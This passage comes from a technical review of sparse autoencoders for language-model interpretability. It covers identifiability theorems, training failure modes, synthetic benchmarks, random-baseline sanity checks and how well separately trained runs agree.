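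This proposition covers the usual ReLU encoders but not TopK, where a latent's activity also depends on the other latents. The argument about coefficients still applies to TopK, because each selected latent outputs its own weighted sum. Nelson and colleagues note that practical identifiability theory exists only for the usual sparse-coding solutions, which such encoders are probably not expressive enough to learn. The classical uniqueness theorems therefore don't apply directly to SAEs.

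Vafaii and colleagues replace the encoder with repeated updates in which active latents suppress others that overlap them. They also change how the dictionary learns, because the ordinary gradient for an atom is proportional to how often that atom is active. If activation frequencies fall as 1/i across 16,384 latents, their analysis with fixed codes implies that the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Their method removes this difference in learning speed under idealised conditions.

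They used activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B to test whether changing latents could alter one attribute of a represented entity without affecting its others. With 524,288 latents, their method scored 0.827, and the best conventional SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. Another method that infers codes iteratively but learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser scored 0.685, so better inference alone doesn't explain the improvement. This agrees with the finding in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the main errors were in the dictionary.

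### Where training can stop

Even if the true dictionary is the best solution, gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Tang and colleagues study this with an approximate loss that considers each atom on its own:

Σᵢ cᵢ ‖Mᵢ − W_dec σ(W_enc Mᵢ)‖²,

where σ is the activation function and cᵢ reflects how often and how strongly atom i occurs alone. If each atom is active with probability p, the approximation is off by at most (Dp)² times the largest squared error on any input. With one active atom per input on average, this bound equals the largest error itself and says nothing. The approximation is thus reliable only for data about as sparse as Cui and colleagues require.

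The approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. As long as each atom activates the same latents, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and in the encoder for a fixed decoder. It need not be jointly convex, so the encoder and decoder can each be optimal given the other while the pair is far from optimal.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two perpendicular atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). The second never activates, so it receives no gradient. The SAE reconstructs both atoms as (½, ½), for a total squared error of 1. The average of the two atoms is the best decoder direction for this encoder, and the encoder already gives the best activations for this decoder. Training that starts from these weights therefore stays there, although two latents could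 reconstruct both atoms perfectly.

They prove that such points are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the atoms among the latents so that at least one latent gets several, the approximate loss has such a point with positive error. This may explain both latents that mix atoms and dead latents, which never activate.

However, these points are not necessarily strong traps. In the example, the first latent's encoder and decoder can turn gradually together until both point along (1, 0), with the error staying at 1 throughout. The second latent can then learn the other atom. Random variation in training might move the parameters along such a path.

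Resampling, a common remedy for dead latents, gives them new weights aimed at poorly reconstructed inputs. Tang and colleagues found that it lowered the final loss of an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. This fits their account, but reviving unused latents would help regardless of why they were inactive. Their own remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions known in advance. On synthetic data, it raised a TopK autoencoder's recovery of the remaining atoms from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent.

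Their explanation of absorption is less complete than Dorrell's. They show that if one latent can respond to all breeds of dog, then training can also end at a solution where one breed has its own latent and the first latent responds to the rest. They don't explain why training would favor this second solution, which Dorrell explains with a penalty.

It is uncertain whether trained SAEs reach the minima that Dorrell describes. He tested his condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text similar to the SAE's training data, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. These results are consistent with the SAE being optimal for its training data. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so they do not show that training found the best dictionary.

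Theorems about the optimum may not predict what a trained SAE learns. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with nested features, varying the degree of nesting, the penalty and the number of latents. For two nested features, the exact optimum merges them, but all 200 initial runs reached a different kind of solution, which persisted in 3,300 more runs with a standard optimiser. These SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but, like the rotated latents above, used the wrong directions. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest learned atom was typically only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones.

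### An algorithm that provably finds the atoms

Chen and colleagues take a more constructive approach and design a training algorithm together with a proof that it works. They first give conditions under which the data determine the atoms:

- The coefficients are nonnegative, and the number of active atoms per input stays below a fixed limit.
- When an atom is active, its coefficient is not negligible on average.
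- Among the inputs that contain one atom, the share that also contain any particular other atom is far below 1/√D.
- The cosines between different atoms approach zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that if another dictionary satisfies the same conditions and produces the same data, its atoms can be sorted into groups that each combine into one atom of M, approximately and up to scale. The result allows for feature splitting and does not require knowing D. The conditions work because averaging the inputs that contain one atom leaves mostly that atom, since each other atom appears in few of those inputs.

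For 10,000 atoms, the third condition limits co-occurrence to well below 1 per cent, but features such as "dog" and "animal" occur together in every input that contains a dog. In simulations with 256 atoms, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the predicted limit of 1/16.

The algorithm is based on an observation about frequencies. In experiments where every atom was active in the same fraction f of inputs, latents learned atoms reliably only if they were active in a similar fraction p. The theory predicts the range

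f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, df),

ignoring logarithmic factors. A latent that is active too often learns from many inputs without its atom, and one that is active too rarely gets almost no gradient. The range becomes narrower when d < √D. Chen and colleagues expect real models to be in this regime, but for 4,096 dimensions that would require more than 16.8 million features.

The bias adaptation algorithm directly controls how often each latent is active, instead of penalising activity. Gradient descent trains the weights but not the biases. At regular intervals, the algorithm measures how often each latent was active, lowers its bias if that frequency exceeds a target, and raises it if the latent was almost never active. Because atoms differ in frequency, the practical version divides the latents into groups with different targets, such as 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent.

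The recovery theorem covers a much simpler version.

| | Version in the proof | Version run on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Target frequency | The same for all latents | Different for each group |
| Biases | Fixed | Adjusted during training |
| Interaction between latents | None | All share one reconstruction error |
| Atoms | Random Gaussian directions with similar frequencies | Unknown |

For the simpler version, Chen and colleagues prove that after a fixed number of steps, every atom has a latent whose cosine with it approaches 1. To keep the latents from interacting, they let the size of the SAE's output shrink to zero. The reconstruction then drops out of the gradient, and each latent moves towards a weighted average of the inputs that activate it. This closely resembles how Christie and colleagues look for one atom at a time. The theorem therefore shows that this averaging finds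 the atoms, not that minimising an SAE's reconstruction error does.

The proof also needs roughly D/pᵏ latents, because it again relies on chance at initialisation. When an input has k equally strong atoms, one of them can switch on a latent by itself only if the latent starts with an unusually large overlap with that atom, which happens with probability of about pᵏ. At the highest frequency the theorem allows for k = 3, the required number is about D³, or 10¹² latents for 10,000 atoms, and the exponent grows with k.

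In simulations, far fewer latents were enough when they shared a reconstruction error. Latents that share an error tend not to learn the same atom twice, as in the networks of Ren and colleagues. The proof does not account for this interaction.

Chen and colleagues ran the grouped version on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma2-2B. On Qwen, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at equal sparsity. On Gemma, it had the lowest absorption score of seven methods, 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the next best. The theorem does not explain this result, because nested features co-occur more than it allows.

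### Comparing the assumptions

None of these results proves that ordinary gradient descent on a standard SAE loss finds an overcomplete dictionary from a random start. The two positive theorems also exclude nested features, for which the penalty changes the dictionary most, according to Dorrell's analysis.

| Result | Concerns | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Optimum | Independent atoms without positive overlap; almost all nonzero inputs 1-sparse; no penalty | The true atoms minimise the error and the activations are correct |
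| Dorrell | Optimum | Any data; L1 penalty; codes chosen freely | Nested features cannot both keep their own latents, and wider SAEs split features further |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Encoder | Overcomplete dictionary; at least two atoms may be active | A one-layer encoder cannot compute every code |
| Vafaii and colleagues | Encoder | Atoms on or off; Gaussian noise; overlap | One weighted sum cannot give the exact probability that an atom is on |
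| Tang and colleagues | Optimum and training | Almost all nonzero inputs 1-sparse; no penalty | Zero loss is possible without recovery, and training can stop at mixed or dead latents |
| Chen and colleagues | Training | Random atoms that rarely occur together; very many latents that do not interact | A simplified algorithm finds every atom |

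## Tests on data with known features and against random baselines

Without a theorem for ordinary SAE training, only experiments can show whether it finds the true atoms. Researchers can count the recovered atoms on synthetic data, and on a language model they can at least check whether a trained SAE does better than one with random parts.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated inputs from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with about 20 atoms active at a time. They gave each SAE the true number of latents and the true sparsity, and they compared TopK with three other designs:

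- BatchTopK keeps k latent activations per input on average over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- Matryoshka requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on.

When all atoms were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. With a long tail of rare atoms, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although those three still explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the inputs.

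The long tail hurt TopK but slightly helped the other designs, probably because it made some atoms much more common than the rest. An atom active in 10 per cent of inputs contributes 100 times as much to the loss as an equally strong atom active in 0.1 per cent, so SAEs tend to learn frequent atoms first. Explained variance also gives frequent atoms more weight, whereas the recovery rate counts all atoms equally.

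An SAE can reconstruct well with directions that match no atom. The best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given input, so using it removes about 12 per cent of the input's squared length. If each further direction removed 12 per cent of the remainder, 20 directions would remove 92 per cent of the original squared length. An SAE's encoder selects directions less effectively than this procedure, but training can adapt the directions to the data.

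### How crowded the space is

The most similar pair among the 3,200 atoms has a cosine of about 0.5, so the coherence bound guarantees a unique code only for inputs with one active atom. The spark condition still makes the codes unique in principle, but they are harder to find than in Bruckstein and colleagues' simulations, which had 200 atoms in the same number of dimensions.

Interference between active atoms is severe here, though it was slight in the previous section's 4,096-dimensional example. If every active coefficient is 1 and the encoder's weights are the true atoms, the interference has a typical size of 0.45, and about 40 of the 3,180 inactive latents receive an input above 1. Keeping the 20 largest inputs would identify only about seven of the active atoms.

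Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be even harder, because the atoms in their setting are independent. Correlations could plausibly make it harder, but atoms could overlap much less in a language model with thousands of dimensions. Failure in their setting therefore need not mean failure in easier ones.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation either, because TopK found nearly all the equally frequent atoms in the same 100 dimensions. The main difference between the two methods is that TopK limits the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK limits the average across the batch. This small change made a large difference, which suggests that training details matter a great deal.

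### Adding correlation and hierarchy

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. An atom's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, compared with about 0.37 in the 100-dimensional data. Besides a long tail of rare atoms, the benchmark has two kinds of dependence:

- **Correlation.** For each input, the generator draws one Gaussian number per atom and activates the atoms whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds set the frequencies, and correlations between the numbers make some atoms tend to occur together.
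- **Hierarchy.** Two thirds of the atoms form 128 trees, in which every parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of a parent can be active at a time, and a stronger parent makes the child stronger. The generator raises the children's probabilities to compensate. For example, a child meant to appear in 5 per cent of inputs, with a parent in 20 per cent, needs a probability of about 25 per cent when the parent is active.

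Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well. They score the decoder by pairing each latent with a different atom and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. They score the encoder by F1, which combines precision (how often the matching atom is present when a latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the atom is present).

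Matryoshka SAEs recovered the atoms best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about as well as each other. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed best but recovered the atoms poorly.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. Atoms overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and most SAEs reconstructed worse. But matching pursuit reconstructed better while its recovery of the atoms declined. It had learned to exploit accidental overlaps, much as the random directions in the calculation above reconstruct inputs without matching any atom. A more powerful encoder can thus widen the gap between reconstruction and recovery.

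Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent atoms. The inputs therefore contained the information needed to detect these atoms, and the SAEs' lower scores reflect the difficulty of learning them without labels.

Chanin later used the AI model Claude to search for better designs, as he describes in *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*. The best one reached an F1 of 0.97 and raised the average cosine from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was an encoder that refines its first estimate of the code. Refining it more than three times seemed to improve reconstruction but make the latents track the atoms less well.

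Even a decoder of the same width trained on the true coefficients reached an average cosine of only about 0.87, because minimising the reconstruction error made its 4,096 directions absorb parts of the atoms that had no latent. Chanin suspects that the new design is partly overfitted to this benchmark, and his first results on language models were mixed.

### How many latents to allow

Allowing more active latents raises recall but lowers precision, because latents detect more occurrences of their atoms but also activate on more inputs that lack them. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and the best value depends on the metric. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the decoder's directions stay accurate when many latents are active, but that for most designs F1 falls once the number passes an optimum. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery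 to Causal Validation*, warns against treating an accurate decoder as proof that the latents activate correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. Raising k from 20 to 100, well above the true average of 34, increased TopK's average best cosine from 0.64 to 0.83. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first, but they did not test TopK.

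The training settings may explain the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned theirs to the benchmark and added a loss term that revives unused Matryoshka latents. The two teams also matched latents to atoms differently, and Shi and colleagues point out that the matching method affects any recovery score. The ranking of designs is therefore less certain than both studies' finding that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery.

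### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights while the decoder learns.

They scored the SAEs in three ways. For interpretability, they tested a language model's descriptions of the latents, much as Heap and colleagues did. For probing, they used a classifier on the one or five latents that best indicated a concept, such as a text's sentiment. For causal editing, they replaced, for example, latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still said its people speak French.

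The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

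On interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did much worse on causal editing, where the soft-frozen decoder did best.

Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three runs per SAE are too few to show that the scores in the remaining comparisons are equal. Many of the editing scores are also uninformative. The editing score averages success in changing the target fact with success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the other two layers, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

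### Weak metrics or failed autoencoders

The baselines suggest that high scores on these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's features. The frozen encoder is the clearest case, because its latents respond to random projections of the input. When probed with one latent, it kept 62 per cent of the trained SAE's accuracy advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. SAEs trained on untrained transformers also score high, which suggests the same weakness in the metrics.

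The baselines are not random enough to support the stronger conclusion that trained SAEs learn nothing real. The encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on the latents' activations, which the encoder determines. Those latents might detect real features even though their decoder directions are random.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal too. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a true atom can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of containing an arbitrary true direction exactly, but this does not rule out partial matches. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, and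 it lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Korznikov and colleagues introduced this baseline because they suspected that training barely moves the directions in ordinary SAEs. In one SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to their starting points. A measurement this early does not show where the directions end up. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between the directions from separate runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

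Frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. But if the metrics cannot detect recovery, they cannot show that TopK has lost its advantage. Elsewhere, Korznikov and colleagues more cautiously describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

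Chanin's audit of the metrics partly answers the criticism. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores on synthetic versions of the tests with how well they recovered the true atoms. Probing scores for combinations of atoms had rank correlations of up to 0.87 with the accuracy of the learned directions, so probing measures something relevant. But on single atoms, nearly every SAE had a probing accuracy above 0.99, while the average cosine between learned directions and true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test that removes spurious correlations did worse, ranking a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

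Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing in this way, because they require real text or a real model. But he measured how much scores change when the same SAE is evaluated again. On the layer of Gemma used in the table, two probing scores from single evaluations must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The trained SAE scored 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder, so evaluating each once could not have reliably distinguished them.

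Other tests can separate trained latents from random directions. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a language model named features found in clinical-trial protocols and wrote new passages to fit each name. *SAE-Audit* then measured how often a feature responded strongly to passages written for a different feature. This happened in 36 to 66 per cent of cases for random directions and individual neurons, and in 2 to 4 per cent for SAE latents. The latents were far more selective, but training an SAE to be sparse could produce selectivity even if its directions differ from the model's own. Applying this test to the frozen baselines would show how much of the selectivity depends on learning the directions.

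## Agreement between separately trained sparse autoencoders

Researchers can't compare an SAE trained on a language model with the model's true atoms, but they can train a second SAE on the same activations and compare the two. Any disagreement limits how accurately both can have recovered the dictionary. For example, if the best-matching directions in two runs have a cosine of 0.7, the angle between them is about 46 degrees. At least one of them must then be about 23 degrees or more from the true atom, wherever it lies, so its cosine with the atom is at most about 0.92.

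Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they recovered the true features, because the runs share the biases of their loss. For example, every run without a labrador latent may tilt its dog direction towards labradors.

### The first comparisons

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their latents, while two with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent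 of an SAE's latents appeared in no other. Some of these had accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported higher agreement. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the 42 per cent, because an average counts partial matches and they compared only decoders. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement was much higher for frequently active latents, with an average of 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 tokens per million and 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2.4 per million.

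Average agreement between SAEs can be low even when they aren't missing atoms. In a synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 atoms. The latents that best matched the atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with them, but the average agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Nearly every atom had a closely matching latent in each run, while the spare latents varied between runs.

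### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two training runs satisfy

‖W_dec − W′_dec Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖ẑ(x) − Πẑ′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every input x. Here Π reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition is informative only if both errors are small.

The first condition does not imply the second. For example, a dictionary might contain the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), along with (1, ½) and (½, 1) scaled to length one. The input (3, 3) is a sum of the first two atoms with coefficients of 3, or of the last two with coefficients of about 2.24. Two encoders can share this dictionary, reconstruct the input perfectly and still activate different latents. Nelson and colleagues build their counterexample around two pairs of atoms like these and put all the other atoms in the same k-dimensional subspace. Their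 theorem shows that stable codes need an extra condition, but it does not show that the dictionaries SAEs learn violate that condition.

The restricted isometry property would be enough, but with 4,096 latents and k = 40 it covers about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version, which has to hold only for vectors whose nonzero entries lie within the combined supports of two independently drawn inputs. Their near-identifiability theorem concerns two SAEs that satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε. It also assumes that:

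- for every latent, two inputs sometimes share that latent and no other, and any two latents sometimes occur in separate inputs that share no latents;
- the codes with a given support spread over a region of positive volume, instead of lying on a thinner set.

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree up to order and sign, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does. The first assumption allows latents to be isolated by intersecting supports, as in the classical uniqueness theorems. While formalising the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of the second assumption was too weak, and they replaced it.

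None of these conditions mentions a true dictionary. Two SAEs that had both absorbed labradors in the same way could satisfy all of them.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative activations and kept the k largest in absolute value, added a penalty for overlap between latents that are active together, and replaced the one-pass encoder with five rounds of refinement. Their synthetic data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and every SAE had 4,096 latents. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

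| Version | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With signed activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Plus overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Plus repeated encoding | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full version is almost perfectly stable. The second row shows that a fairly stable dictionary can come with unstable codes. A standard solver given the same learned dictionaries reached a code overlap of 0.914, so most of the instability came from the encoder.

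On Pythia, the full version reconstructed best but agreed least. Crowded directions are unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement. Adding the penalty to the signed SAE lowered the overlap measure that the penalty uses from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the value of about 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, but the codes agreed less afterwards.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small. If Pythia has far more than 4,096 features, each run can learn different ones. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues with 80 latents for 800 atoms, the agreement between two runs was only 0.60. Either way, the theorem has little bearing on the Pythia results, because the squared reconstruction error was 0.15 to 0.18 on inputs of length one, and the guarantee becomes exact only as that error approaches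 zero.

### Signed codes and the low TopK score

TopK's score of 0.606 on synthetic data is surprisingly low, because Song and colleagues found that TopK matched the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97 in their own test. Negative coefficients could explain the difference. Nelson and colleagues drew the coefficients from a Gaussian distribution and kept those largest in absolute value, so about half of the active ones were negative. A standard TopK SAE needs two opposite latents for each atom whose coefficient can be positive or negative, so the data require 8,192 latents, twice the 4,096 available.

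If each run learned a random half of these, a given atom would have no latent with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Two runs could then match 62.5 per cent of their latents exactly. The rest would match by chance with cosines of about 0.1, making the average cosine about 0.67. Each run would fail to reconstruct about half of the inputs' squared length. The measured similarity was 0.606 and the measured error was 0.447, both close to these predictions.

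But Song and colleagues also used Gaussian coefficients of both signs, with as many latents as atoms. Their data had only 16 atoms in eight dimensions, where chance matches are much closer. The best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.7 with a given atom. Learning a random half of the signed directions would therefore give an average between 0.8 and 0.9, still below 0.97. Signed codes probably account for most of TopK's low score in the larger test, but TopK can sometimes find the atoms despite them. On Pythia, allowing signs raised similarity only from 0.813 to 0.873.

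### A theory of atomic features

The theory of Peng and colleagues predicts where SAEs should agree. They assume that a language model's representation of every input is exactly x = Mz, where z is nonnegative and has at most k nonzero coefficients. The dictionary M must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries.

By the first theorem, no other dictionary is as efficient as M. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem compares M with dictionaries that have the same number of atoms and the same k, whereas Peng and colleagues let both vary. Suppose M has 100,000 atoms and k = 50. Any other dictionary that represents every input exactly and satisfies the same isometry condition needs at least 50 active atoms for some input, or at least 100 if it has fewer than 100,000 atoms. To prove this, Peng and colleagues write each atom of M as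 a sparse combination of the other dictionary's atoms. They then show that if the other dictionary never needs 2k active atoms, each atom of M can be paired with a different atom of the other dictionary, which therefore has at least as many atoms as M.

The theorem requires every possible set of k atoms to occur together, with varied coefficients. Nested features break this assumption, and so do features that exclude each other, such as "begins with a" and "begins with b".

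Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and only approximate their inputs, so the tests rely on the recovery principle described earlier, which guarantees that even such a small dictionary recovers the most common atoms. A larger dictionary leaves less out, so it recovers more of them. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover about twice as many. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of this principle on the embedding models Gemini and Nemotron.

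**Larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones.** In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072 latents. A match required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

**SAEs trained on different texts should share common features.** When SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of their directions matched. Some of the collections overlapped, which makes matches more likely. However, at most 15 per cent of principal components (the directions of greatest variance) matched across the same collections.

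**Large SAEs should represent both general and specific features.** Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of word beginnings, places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some general latents, like the "a" latent described earlier, got worse at intermediate sizes and recovered at larger ones.

Dorrell's result that nested features cannot both keep their own latents depends on the L1 penalty, so it does not rule out the return of general features under TopK. TopK has no L1 penalty and only limits the number of active latents. The "a" latent survived when that limit was looser.

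Peng and colleagues explain the intermediate sizes by how many latents are available to a family. A single latent has to mix the parent with its two children. Two latents can each combine the parent with one child, but then no latent responds to the whole family. Three can represent the parent and both children. Consistent with this, the median cosine between Gemini latents for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

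These results are evidence that SAEs of many sizes find some of the same directions. They do not establish that each of these directions is a true atom, because the recovery principle assumes the postulate and different SAEs could learn the same mixture of atoms.

### Why reports of stability differ

Large SAEs can overlap by only 30 per cent even though 70 per cent of a small SAE's features persist. About 3,000 of the 4,096 Gemini directions persisted, which is only 2 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE. The other 98 per cent could vary from run to run without changing the 70 per cent figure. Small SAEs also contain mostly common features, and Paulo and Belrose found that common features are the most stable, as did Song and colleagues.

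Embeddings may also be easier than activations inside a language model, and Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream to later work. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found similar stability in GPT-2's residual stream. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and checked how often each latent's direction reappeared in another run, again requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75 per cent of other runs. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. The type of activation therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion, which includes the encoder, and their larger SAEs probably matter more.

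Stability also depends on k, the number of active latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62 to 50 per cent. Too small a k can also cause problems, as the "a" latent showed. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, at 81 per cent with about 62 active latents, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at k = 64. Higher agreement alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer a method, since a penalty can push every run towards the same wrong dictionary.

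Some unstable latents may be different ways of representing the same real subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary atoms and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary atoms almost perfectly in every run. The atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane. The uniqueness theorems exclude this ambiguity by requiring a large enough spark.

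The evidence is weaker for GPT-2. Unstable latents from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, but this subspace was not small. Its effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for stable latents.

Agreement distinguishes trained from untrained networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable. Automated descriptions of the latents could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found.

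### How much data agreement requires

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's criterion to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Both cosines also at least 0.7 |
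|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but almost none of the directions matched well. The share of matching latents depends heavily on the threshold here too. For Pythia-160M at 50 million tokens, it was 15 per cent at a threshold of 0.7, 38 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 0.3.

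It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. These claims cannot both be true at their fixed batch size of 2,048, so the SAEs with more data may also have trained for longer.

The SAEs may not have been independent. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely unless both started from the same random weights. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2 and two different descriptions. Latents may therefore be matched to the same partner partly because the SAEs shared a starting point, rather than because both runs found the same feature.

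Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data eventually learns the same directions as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss and that every minimum has the same directions, but more data cannot guarantee either condition. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.
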